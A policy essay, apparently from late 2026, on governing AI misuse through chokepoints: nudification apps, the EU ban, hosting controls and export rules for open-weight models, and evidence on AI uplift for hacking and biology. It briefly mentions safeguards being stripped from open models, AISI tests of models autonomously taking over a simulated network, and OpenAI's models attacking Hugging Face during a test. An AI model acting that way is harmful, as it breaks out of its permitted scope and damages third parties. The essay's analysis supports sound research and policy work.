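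The Tech Transparency Project reports that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, using estimates from the analytics firm AppMagic. These totals cover all uses of the apps, many of which are general photo editors or video generators, and nobody knows what share of their users ever made a fake nude. Its earlier investigation, *Dangerous by Design*, reported 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue for a different list of apps. The elevenfold difference in downloads comes at least partly from adding larger apps to the list, so it is weak evidence of growth in nudification.

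Three days after the group asked it for comment, Apple explicitly prohibited apps that generate intimate images without consent and tightened its rules on hidden features.

### Apps in disguise

In November 2026 WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and web domains that hid tools for making sexual deepfakes. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarises the investigation. The apps were disguised as language tutors, workout coaches and makers of pet portraits. When someone installed one, it contacted a server that controlled whether they saw the innocent or the explicit version. Arriving through an explicit ad on Facebook or Instagram seems to have been one trigger for the explicit version.

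Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, found that the network had registered about 30 new websites a week at its busiest. In September, 27 of the apps were on Google's Play Store, with a combined total of more than 350,000 downloads. WIRED linked the network to Chinese developers and a company registered in Hong Kong. Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED asked about them. Apple said the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers had changed the content afterwards. Google had already removed most of the apps in its store.

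This operator could easily replace an app, but it still had to find customers, and it did so mainly through Meta. Meta said it had banned the Hong Kong company from advertising in 2025, but in 2026 Bouchaud found tens of thousands of explicit ads linked to the network, placed under false payer names. After WIRED sent Meta the list of domains, Meta took action against 11,600 advertising accounts. Similar ads and apps were still appearing when WIRED finished its report.

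In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong maker of a nudification app that had run more than 87,000 ads on its platforms, according to The Next Web (2026). In 2026 Indicator counted at least 11,000 ads for such tools on Meta, many from repeat offenders who were easy to detect. Tech Transparency Project traced sexually explicit ads for AI apps to GatherOne, a Chinese reseller of Meta's advertising. Katie Paul, who runs the group, says Meta could block these ads before they appear but would lose revenue. Meta says it works aggressively to keep such ads off its services.

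Like most gatekeepers, Meta probably has little to lose by dropping any single bad advertiser. But Paul says the Chinese resellers as a group bring Meta billions of dollars, and stricter checks would also slow down their lawful advertising.

Stopping the ads and the apps might not keep teenagers from using nudification services. Chad Steel, who led the George Mason survey, said many already know how to reach the services through messaging apps or directly on the web.

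### The European ban

The EU added its ban to the AI Act in 2026, and it applies from 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that nobody may put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers putting a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, and deployers may not use a system to make them. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide turnover if higher, Tech Policy Press reports.

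The second part could cover the photo editors and face-swapping apps that the American app-store tests found, even if their developers never mention nudity. Its effect on open models is less certain because the ban refers to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a bare model as only a component of a system. The ban may therefore not cover a developer who publishes weights on Hugging Face, though it does cover a company that builds an app on them. AI Forensics argues that the ban will miss the point for this reason.

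On the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis and Shultz checked the ten most visited nudification websites and could still open nine of them in Germany and Italy. They uploaded an AI-generated photo of a woman to all ten. None rejected the photo because of its content, eight began to undress the woman without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total.

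Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier Ban* (2026) reports that WIRED covered the audit under a headline about the ban not working, and that Shultz said the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition". The test shows that the sites were available and had no visible safeguard beyond a warning or a box for users to confirm they have consent. It does not quite prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the woman in the test photo did not exist. Testing with a real person's photo would have meant making an intimate image of someone, so Mantzarlis and Shultz propose a legal exception for tests with photos donated by volunteers, or a right for regulators to see how sites process uploads.

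The audit's other limitation is its timing. An audit on the first day can show that the sites did not withdraw in advance, as law-abiding companies usually do, but it cannot measure enforcement that had not begun. Each member state has to appoint an authority to police the ban, and Belgium, Austria and Croatia had not done so. Eight of the ten sites operate from outside the EU, so a fine may be impossible to collect. The Commission started with companies it can reach, demanding on the same day that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026).

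### Did the chokepoints fail, or did nobody use them?

These services may survive because chokepoints do not work against them. An operator who loses an app submits another under a different name, and a model removed from one site reappears on another. Civitai replaced card payments with cryptocurrency. MrDeepfakes lost an essential supplier, but people kept posting fake images on other forums.

The other explanation is that the companies that could stop the services have mostly kept serving them. Amazon or Cloudflare served most of the 85 sites in July 2025. In December 2026 Mantzarlis and Shultz found that the biggest sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google. The San Francisco lawsuits and the FTC's letters were aimed at operators, and the Take It Down Act's removal duties concern published images. None of these measures penalised a company for hosting a nudification site or processing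 its payments. In the spam trade, by contrast, banks closed accounts because card networks threatened them with fines.

The second explanation fits hosting and sign-in better, since a supplier that never refused a customer has not been tested as a chokepoint. The first fits app stores better. Apple and Google removed apps, blocked search terms and rewrote their rules, and the operators responded by disguising their apps in ways that reviewers could not easily detect. Either explanation could fit payment, because no one has published purchases from these sites comparable to the hundreds that researchers made from spammers.

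The most useful evidence for deciding between these explanations would come from cutting off all the leading sites at once. If Cloudflare, Google and the payment firms dropped them in the same week and traffic returned to its old level within a month or two, the chokepoints would have failed. If traffic stayed low for a year, the sites would have survived earlier because their suppliers tolerated them. Researchers would learn much less if suppliers dropped one site at a time, because its customers could move to another.

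The EU ban may provide a weaker version of this experiment. Before it began, the top ten sites had about 6.3 million monthly visits from the EU and 32 million from elsewhere. If EU visits fall by two thirds while visits from elsewhere stay the same, the ban has probably had an effect. If visits from nearby countries rise by a similar amount, Europeans may be using VPNs to hide their location. Researchers could also compare countries that enforce the ban early with those that have not yet appointed an authority, as economists did with American states that limited sales of cold medicine in different years. The comparison would be imperfect because a site that closes disappears from every country.

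Test purchases would show whether the surviving sites had become harder to use. Before and after each intervention, researchers could record the price of an image, the payment methods accepted and the share of orders that fail. A service that takes only cryptocurrency and changes its address every week might lose most of its schoolboy customers, even if more determined ones stay.

Data on visits and purchases still leave out images made through messaging apps or privately at home. Only repeated surveys of victims can include those, and the current surveys are too inconsistent to reveal a trend. One found that 6% of teenagers had been targeted and another found more than a third, so they don't provide a single baseline. Researchers would have to ask the same question of comparable samples every year, starting before enforcement begins.

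## Can hosts and cloud providers control models too large for home computers?

Hosts can control most use of the largest open-weight models, because few people own a machine that could run one. A firm that runs a model for its customers can identify them, read their requests and cut them off. A cloud company that only rents out machines can close a customer's account, but it usually cannot see what the customer is doing with the machine. In the summer of 2026 American officials considered making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, but had not done so by late November.

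### What a host can see

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 TB even when each is rounded to 4 bits. Eight data-centre chips with 192 GB of memory each can barely hold it. If each chip rents for $3 an hour (an illustrative price), the server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,000 a month. Few individuals would pay that, but someone who needs the model for one evening could rent the server for less than $100. Most customers spend even less, because they send their requests to a hosting firm that shares each server among many users and charges per token.

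How much a host knows depends on what it rents out.

| What the customer rents | What the host knows | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model that the host runs | The account, the payment, and every request and answer it chooses to log | Filter requests, stop offering the model, limit or close the account |
| A virtual server (a share of a machine, running the customer's software) | The account, the payment, how many chips are in use, how much data moves | Switch the server off, or search it if the customer has not encrypted the data |
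| A bare machine (a whole physical server) | The account, the payment, power use, how much data moves and to which addresses | Switch the machine off or disconnect it |

On a bare machine, the customer installs all the software. If the customer encrypts the disk and the connection, the host sees only that eight chips are busy, which could also mean that a firm is sorting insurance claims or a laboratory is simulating proteins. A host could reserve the right to inspect machines in its contracts, but many lawful customers rent bare machines to keep their data private.

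The renter can also change the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, estimated that stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that can build exploits, costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The renter can then sell access to the altered model and become a host too. The cloud company supplying the machines may be the only firm in the chain that a regulator can find.

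### Monitoring and refusing

The best recent evidence of what monitoring can achieve comes from a closed model. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic described new defences in October 2026 against customers who collect Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models. Anthropic stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, ran a two-stage detector over requests, and cut suspicious accounts' quotas before banning them. It reported that these measures reduced the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, and it banned tens of thousands of accounts.

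Anthropic put the detector's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applied to accounts, a host with a million honest customers might still wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them. Anthropic also lost revenue and spent a good deal of engineering time, which a small hosting firm might not be able to afford.

Anthropic asked other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences, because copiers would otherwise move to the least protected service. The problem is worse for open-weight models. Someone who wants Claude's answers has to get them from Anthropic or a licensed host, but anyone with enough chips can offer Kimi K3. If one host filters hacking requests, a customer can switch within minutes to a host that doesn't and get the same model. Refusing such requests therefore has much more effect when a rule requires every host to do it.

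Moonshot has made its Kimi K3 model slightly easier to control. The licence requires firms that sell access to the model to make a deal with Moonshot first, according to the newsletter Interconnected, which says this revenue makes regulation easier. A company that signs contracts with American hosts and collects money from them is more exposed to American law than one that only puts a file online.

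### Checking who the customer is

Banks must verify customers' identities before opening an account, and cloud companies can do the same. They can ask a person for an identity document, or a company for its registration and the name of its ultimate owner, and check the names against lists of banned customers. Identity checks are most useful for bare machines, where the host cannot monitor requests. They discourage people who want to stay anonymous, and they give police a name if an attack is traced to the server.

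American export rules already make such checks a condition of some chip sales. A rule in force since 15 January 2026 allows case-by-case approval of some advanced chips for China, such as Nvidia's H200, if the exporter meets conditions that include customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. According to PolicyRisk, the exporter has to give the government a list of intended remote users who are in China or six other countries, or whose parent company is there. It also has to confirm limits on transfers of model weights. These conditions apply only to shipments under such licences, so they don't create a general duty for cloud companies to know their customers.

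People lie in identity checks, as the Chinese laboratories with fraudulent Claude accounts did. But a customer renting bare machines by the month leaves more evidence than someone with a free trial, and a host can justify spending an hour checking an account worth $17,000 a month.

### The dispute over Chinese models

American officials were discussing restrictions on Chinese AI developers before Kimi K3. The usual proposal was to add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export without a licence. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

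Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Between those dates, technology shares fell and the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration supported open models but not the theft of intellectual property, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. He also said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". The Commerce Department was investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms had access to advanced American chips, but an official described talks about listing Moonshot as preliminary, according to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. Officials were also reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for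 hosting Chinese models, according to an essay in Lawfare.

These proposals would have had quite different effects. Z.ai (also called Zhipu) is already on the Entity List, but it still published GLM-5.3, and Americans could download it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes an earlier listing plan as effectively a ban on using Chinese models without a licence, which seems too strong because anyone can download the files. Treasury sanctions generally forbid Americans to deal with the sanctioned company, so they could block the agreements that Kimi K3's licence requires. Liability for hosts would apply even to a model whose developer requires no agreement.

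The effect of host liability would depend on what triggered it. Making hosts liable for offering any Chinese model, whatever their customers did with it, would amount to a ban on hosting those models. If a host were liable only for ignoring a warning about a particular customer, it would be like a landlord who knowingly lets a pirate radio station stay on the roof.

On 24 July more than 230 companies and organisations answered with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open-weight models let small organisations use advanced AI without paying top prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give defenders the same tools as attackers. They accepted that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but opposed a ban. They also wanted the law to punish unlawful extraction from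 closed models without restricting distillation in general.

Many signatories had a direct interest in the question of liability, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, smaller hosting firms such as CoreWeave, Together AI and Fireworks AI, and Hugging Face. These firms supply Chinese developers short of chips with computing power they could not build themselves. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* calls this "an amplifying effect". OpenAI also signed, two days after Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described it as sharing Anthropic's concerns about open models.

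### Anthropic's position and its critics

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a company statement denying that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

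Amodei disagrees with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. He thinks biology may favour attackers, since a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing a defence could take years. He would settle such questions by testing models before release. He accepts that the tests would have to be worldwide and include China. He thinks this is possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons.

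Critics questioned Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest firms from competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's complaint about distillation odd, since AI companies have been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. It also pointed out that the summer's most instructive incident, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, did not involve open weights.

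Anthropic would gain if customers had fewer alternatives, but that does not make Amodei's argument about attackers wrong. The argument works against a ban on use by businesses but less well against a duty on hosts, because an attacker who cannot run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model at home may have to rent from a legitimate American business. Amodei does not discuss what hosts should do in his statement, although someone would have to enforce mandatory tests when a foreign developer refuses them.

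Some of the proposals made that summer would give hosts that job. MacCarthy, writing in Tech Policy Press, calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but would not exempt such models from duties to reduce risk. An essay in Just Security suggests that any model, Chinese or American, should have to pass safety assessments before it enters the market. Another essay there expects cloud providers and large buyers to adopt testing standards voluntarily before government contracts make them compulsory, and cites a security guideline that became a condition for defence contractors. Hosts could then offer models that passed and refuse those that failed, but the tests would not show a cloud company which model a customer had installed on a bare machine.

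### What Washington had decided by December

The Trump administration had not restricted Chinese models or punished their developers. On 20 November, AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, described a plan to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage use without new restrictions that might anger business or Beijing. President Trump had just met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and spoken warmly about China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

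Congress was concentrating on what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Zhou notes that the draft also covers "derivative models", which people make by retraining, distilling or merging the originals, or by rounding their weights. The definition closes the loophole that makers of designer precursors exploited, but someone still has to prove where a renamed model came from.

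It is already difficult to track which models are in use. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi, so a programmer could use a Chinese model without choosing one. House committees that spent seven months investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere found that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, their recommendations include a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. The committees also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

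### Three attempts to draw the line

Governments made or proposed three other rules in 2026 that depended on who runs a model or the chips under it.

| Rule | What it restricts | Who has to act | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive to Anthropic, 12 June | Foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The developer | Every other model, open or closed |
| US remote-access rule, 19 November | Advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Chip exporters and data centres | Americans running Chinese models |
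| China's draft, October | Transfer of models abroad and their deployment there | Chinese developers | Foreigners' access through online services |

The operator of a closed model can cut off every user, as happened after the June directive. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export the two models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone for 18 days (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

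No order could have done the same to Kimi K3 after 27 July. But the directive was hard to follow because it relied on facts a host does not collect. A host cannot tell from an email address and a payment card whether a customer in California is an American or a French engineer on a temporary visa. A rule based on the country where a company has its headquarters would have been easier to follow. It is also debatable whether answering a foreigner's question from an American server counts as exporting the model.

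Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, confirmed this in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Malaysian data centre with no Chinese owner could still rent its chips to a Chinese developer. The rule that applies from 19 November closed this gap by requiring a licence for advanced chips if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). A data centre that wants more chips therefore has to know who its customers are and who owns those customers.

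A few days later the Commerce Department put the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and six other Asian firms on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of chips being diverted but did not claim that any had been. The seven firms now need a licence to receive anything covered by American export rules, and the department will refuse by default. The listing threatens a foreign host through its supplier, much as the card networks threatened sellers through their banks.

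In July both governments signalled that they might restrict open-weight models, according to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. If China adopts its October draft as written, a Chinese developer could still sell foreigners answers from its own servers, but handing over the model or deploying it abroad would come under control. Foreign customers would then depend on hosts that the Chinese government can reach, and American hosts could lose their supply of new Chinese models. If publishing weights counts as a transfer, the draft could also lengthen the diffusion lag considerably, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

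### Would hosting just move abroad?

The main practical objection to controlling hosts is that a published model can move to another country in hours, and an American customer can pay a foreign host as easily as a domestic one. An anonymous service can also move again each time somebody shuts it down, as the nudification sites have done.

Hosts need advanced chips, and American companies design most of them. The remote-access rule and the Megaspeed listing both use this dependence to restrict data centres abroad. The Business Times (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such chips entirely. If the report is right, Chinese developers cannot easily replace foreign data centres.

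But that evidence is about training, which takes thousands of chips for months, whereas running Kimi K3 takes eight chips. A criminal service with two or three servers would hardly count as receiving "significant" computing power, and hosts in China can use domestic chips to run the model. Chip controls are therefore much better at slowing the development of the next model than at stopping people from using the current one.

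Rules on hosts would affect lawful businesses more than attackers, because many businesses would not move to a foreign host to keep using a model. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers, to keep its data separate and protected. If those providers had to drop Qwen, Airbnb would probably switch models rather than send customers' messages to a host in Shenzhen. That would help if the aim is to reduce dependence on Chinese technology, which worries the House committees, but it would do little to stop an attacker.

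Shutting down American open-weight development would also lead governments, universities and startups that cannot afford to train their own models to build on Chinese ones, an essay in Just Security argues. Requiring hosts to check customers and act on abuse would avoid most of this shift, since the rule would apply equally to every model they offer and would not stop anyone from publishing weights.

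### What happens when smaller models catch up

Hosts can control an ability only until models that run on home computers have it too. Small models keep improving, and people can train them on the answers of larger ones. If an ability first appears in a closed model, then reaches a large open-weight model four months later and a model that fits on a gaming card twelve months after the closed one, hosts' checks would make a difference to that ability for about eight months. Both figures come from the range of estimates for the diffusion lag, and the twelve-month figure dates from 2025.

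An eight-month head start can still help if defenders use it, as they did with their early access to Mythos Preview. Control over hosts could extend the head start, at least against attackers who would otherwise have rented the large model.

The delay also matters more when attackers and defenders are competing. Someone defending a network with this year's large model may have the advantage over an attacker whose home computer can only match last year's. A newer model gives the victim no such protection when the task is fixed, such as making a fake nude from a photo. Image models that fit on one graphics card can already do this, so controlling hosts affects only the commercial services.

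Rules on hosts would therefore need revising much faster than the American limits on encryption keys. A regulator who kept a list of abilities for hosts to block would have to remove each ability once models on ordinary computers had it. Otherwise, hosts would be paying for checks that no longer kept the ability from anyone.

### Are model weights speech?

Bernstein challenged the encryption rules under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. The court's reasoning in his case fits model weights poorly, because people don't read weights to learn what a developer thinks. But weights produce text, and researchers publish and study them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

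The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas showed them. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To forbid a film, it must go to court and prove its case, and the court must decide promptly. A licensing office for model weights could follow the same procedure, although judging a model's hacking ability takes longer than reviewing a film. A 64-day wait for a licence would have doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind closed models.

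Supporters of host rules can reply that the rules would not make anyone get permission to publish a model. Moonshot could still publish its weights, and Americans could still download, study and run them. A duty to check the identity of someone renting eight chips applies whatever he runs on them, so it has little to do with speech.

Liability for particular models is harder to defend on this ground. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that booksellers facing that risk would stock only books they had inspected, so the public would lose lawful books too. If weights are speech, a host could make the same argument against liability for a model whose dangers it had no way of knowing. Liability that starts after a warning or a failed safety test would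 meet most of this objection.

The government's reason for a rule matters too. The House committees object partly that Chinese models carry their developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices" into American companies. A court that considered weights speech would probably be much more suspicious of a rule against those ideas than of one based on a model's measured ability to build exploits.

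## Which harms can one person cause without selling anything?

Someone running an open-weight model for himself can make abuse images of a child or attack a company's network without any customers. Rules on large-scale deployment do not apply to him because he is not providing a service to anyone. This is the strongest objection to relying on those rules, and it is correct for some of the worst harms. Many everyday harms from AI still require either customers or a large number of victims, and both make the person responsible easier to find.

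### Sorting the harms

Whether rules on selling can control a harm depends on whether the harm needs many customers, whether it needs many victims, and whether one success can be catastrophic, meaning that it kills or seriously hurts thousands of people.

| Harm | Many customers? | Many victims? | One success catastrophic? | What a rule on selling AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion apps | Yes | Yes | No | Most of what is needed |
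| Automated hiring | Usually | Yes | No | Most of it, if the rule also covers tools that employers build for themselves |
| Fraud | No | Usually | Rarely | Some, though banks and phone companies can do more |
| Private abuse images | No | No | No | Little |
| Network intrusion | No | No | For some targets | Little, except against attackers who buy access |
| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes | Almost nothing |

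Companion apps chat with people as a friend or romantic partner would. Their customers are also their possible victims, so an app can make a million teenagers dependent on it only if a million teenagers can find it. Someone who sets up a companion on his own computer may harm himself, but he is not harming anyone else.

Software that ranks job applicants does the most harm when it wrongly rejects the same kinds of people again and again. Suppliers usually sell it to many employers. A large employer could build its own tool from an open-weight model, but it would still have an address, records and rejected applicants who can sue. The EU's AI Act also covers systems that a company builds for its own use.

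A fraudster needs no customers but usually needs many targets, because most people don't fall for the trick. If one target in 1,000 pays $2,000, he has to call or message 50,000 people to make $100,000, and the 50 who pay send money to an account that a bank can close. Frauds on a single company are harder to stop this way. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues.

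Making abuse images takes one offender and one photo of a child. It can devastate the child, but it does not hurt thousands of people at once. Someone who breaks into computer systems also needs only one victim. Most intrusions cost a company money, but one that shuts down hospitals, or corrupts software that thousands of companies install, can hurt people far from the original target. A single release of a contagious virus could hurt many people, because the disease spreads without further help from the person who made it.

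### Private abuse images

The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It put 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category in British law. In 2023, it counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be illegal.

These figures cover what the charity's analysts found online, so they exclude images that someone makes on their own computer and never shares. The rise in videos probably reflects better video models as well as more offenders, but it is still good evidence that people can get tools that no legitimate company sells.

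A rule on selling can remove some of the supply of AI-generated sexual images of children. It can close commercial nudification services, which some schoolchildren use on classmates, and it lets police charge offenders who sell models made to depict particular children. But image models that run on one graphics card are already public, and one person can use them to make such images without selling anything. The child may not know the images exist, so police may never receive the complaint that would start an investigation.

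### Breaking into a company's network

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two closed OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. Zero Energy, as the network is called, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security than The Last Ones, which Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete, in April, and AISI did not deliberately build a way into it.

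AISI built Zero Energy over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The times and costs in the table come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
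| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides applying known techniques, the two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on its networks before.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test cannot show whether a model would avoid detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more starting access than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold inside. The test is therefore better evidence that the models can move through a hardened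 network than that they can get into one. AISI plans to test the two separately.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what OpenAI's customers can do. But testing without safeguards is the right way to estimate what people could do with an equally capable open-weight model, because anyone who has the model's files can remove its safeguards.

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged four to seven months behind in hacking ability. If that still holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Counting from the older GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use in September, the date could be as early as January. On private benchmarks the lag is eight to ten months, which would mean a match with GPT-6.2 Astra in the summer or early autumn.

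These dates are extrapolations from a handful of models. AISI warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that closed models had made in April. Among later releases, Kimi K3 was far behind at writing exploits, but GLM-5.3 then did much better. The date also depends on a Chinese company deciding to publish such a model, which China's proposed controls could prevent. Some time in 2027 seems more likely than not, but the evidence is too weak to name a month.

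At first, most attackers would probably need a host to run a model that good, which would give regulators some hold over them.

Attackers are already using weaker models. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said in November it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to closed ones. A rule on deployment could cover the resellers, because they have customers, but not an attacker who runs an open model himself. So far, the attacks have exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good security could prevent nearly all of them. They are also easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier.

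### Biological weapons

AI helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer, but the largest laboratory trial found little effect on whether they could do the physical lab work.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest set. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts who used only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices did not use them as effectively as they could have. Almost 90% of participants said that safeguards gave them little difficulty.

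AI agents also do well without a human partner. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested eight leading models on practical tasks in molecular biology, such as writing instructions for laboratory robots, and compared the results with 175 hours of work by human experts. The agents matched or exceeded the experts.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this ability carries over to the laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and blocked AI for the rest.

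| Result | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the AI group got further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

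This trial leaves open whether AI makes a difference. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by two and a half. The models are also well over a year old. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials without attracting attention, which would have been a serious obstacle for someone with criminal plans.

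An expert might be more dangerous than a novice. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more, but they could test this only for growing cells, and few of their participants had much experience.

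One of the trial's organisers explains the problem with relying on written tests in a post published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew how much this would help a novice in the lab.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial with a larger effect, in which AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgment about a hypothetical case, but a doubling would be serious even if the starting risk is small.

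Evidence on open-weight models is thin. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. The test measured the model's safeguards more than how much it would help a novice. The developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Reflection's own model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant.

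If every developer used Reflection's comparison and asked only whether its model adds to what people can already download, one careless release would lower the standard for everyone who publishes later.

### Keeping the most dangerous models unpublished

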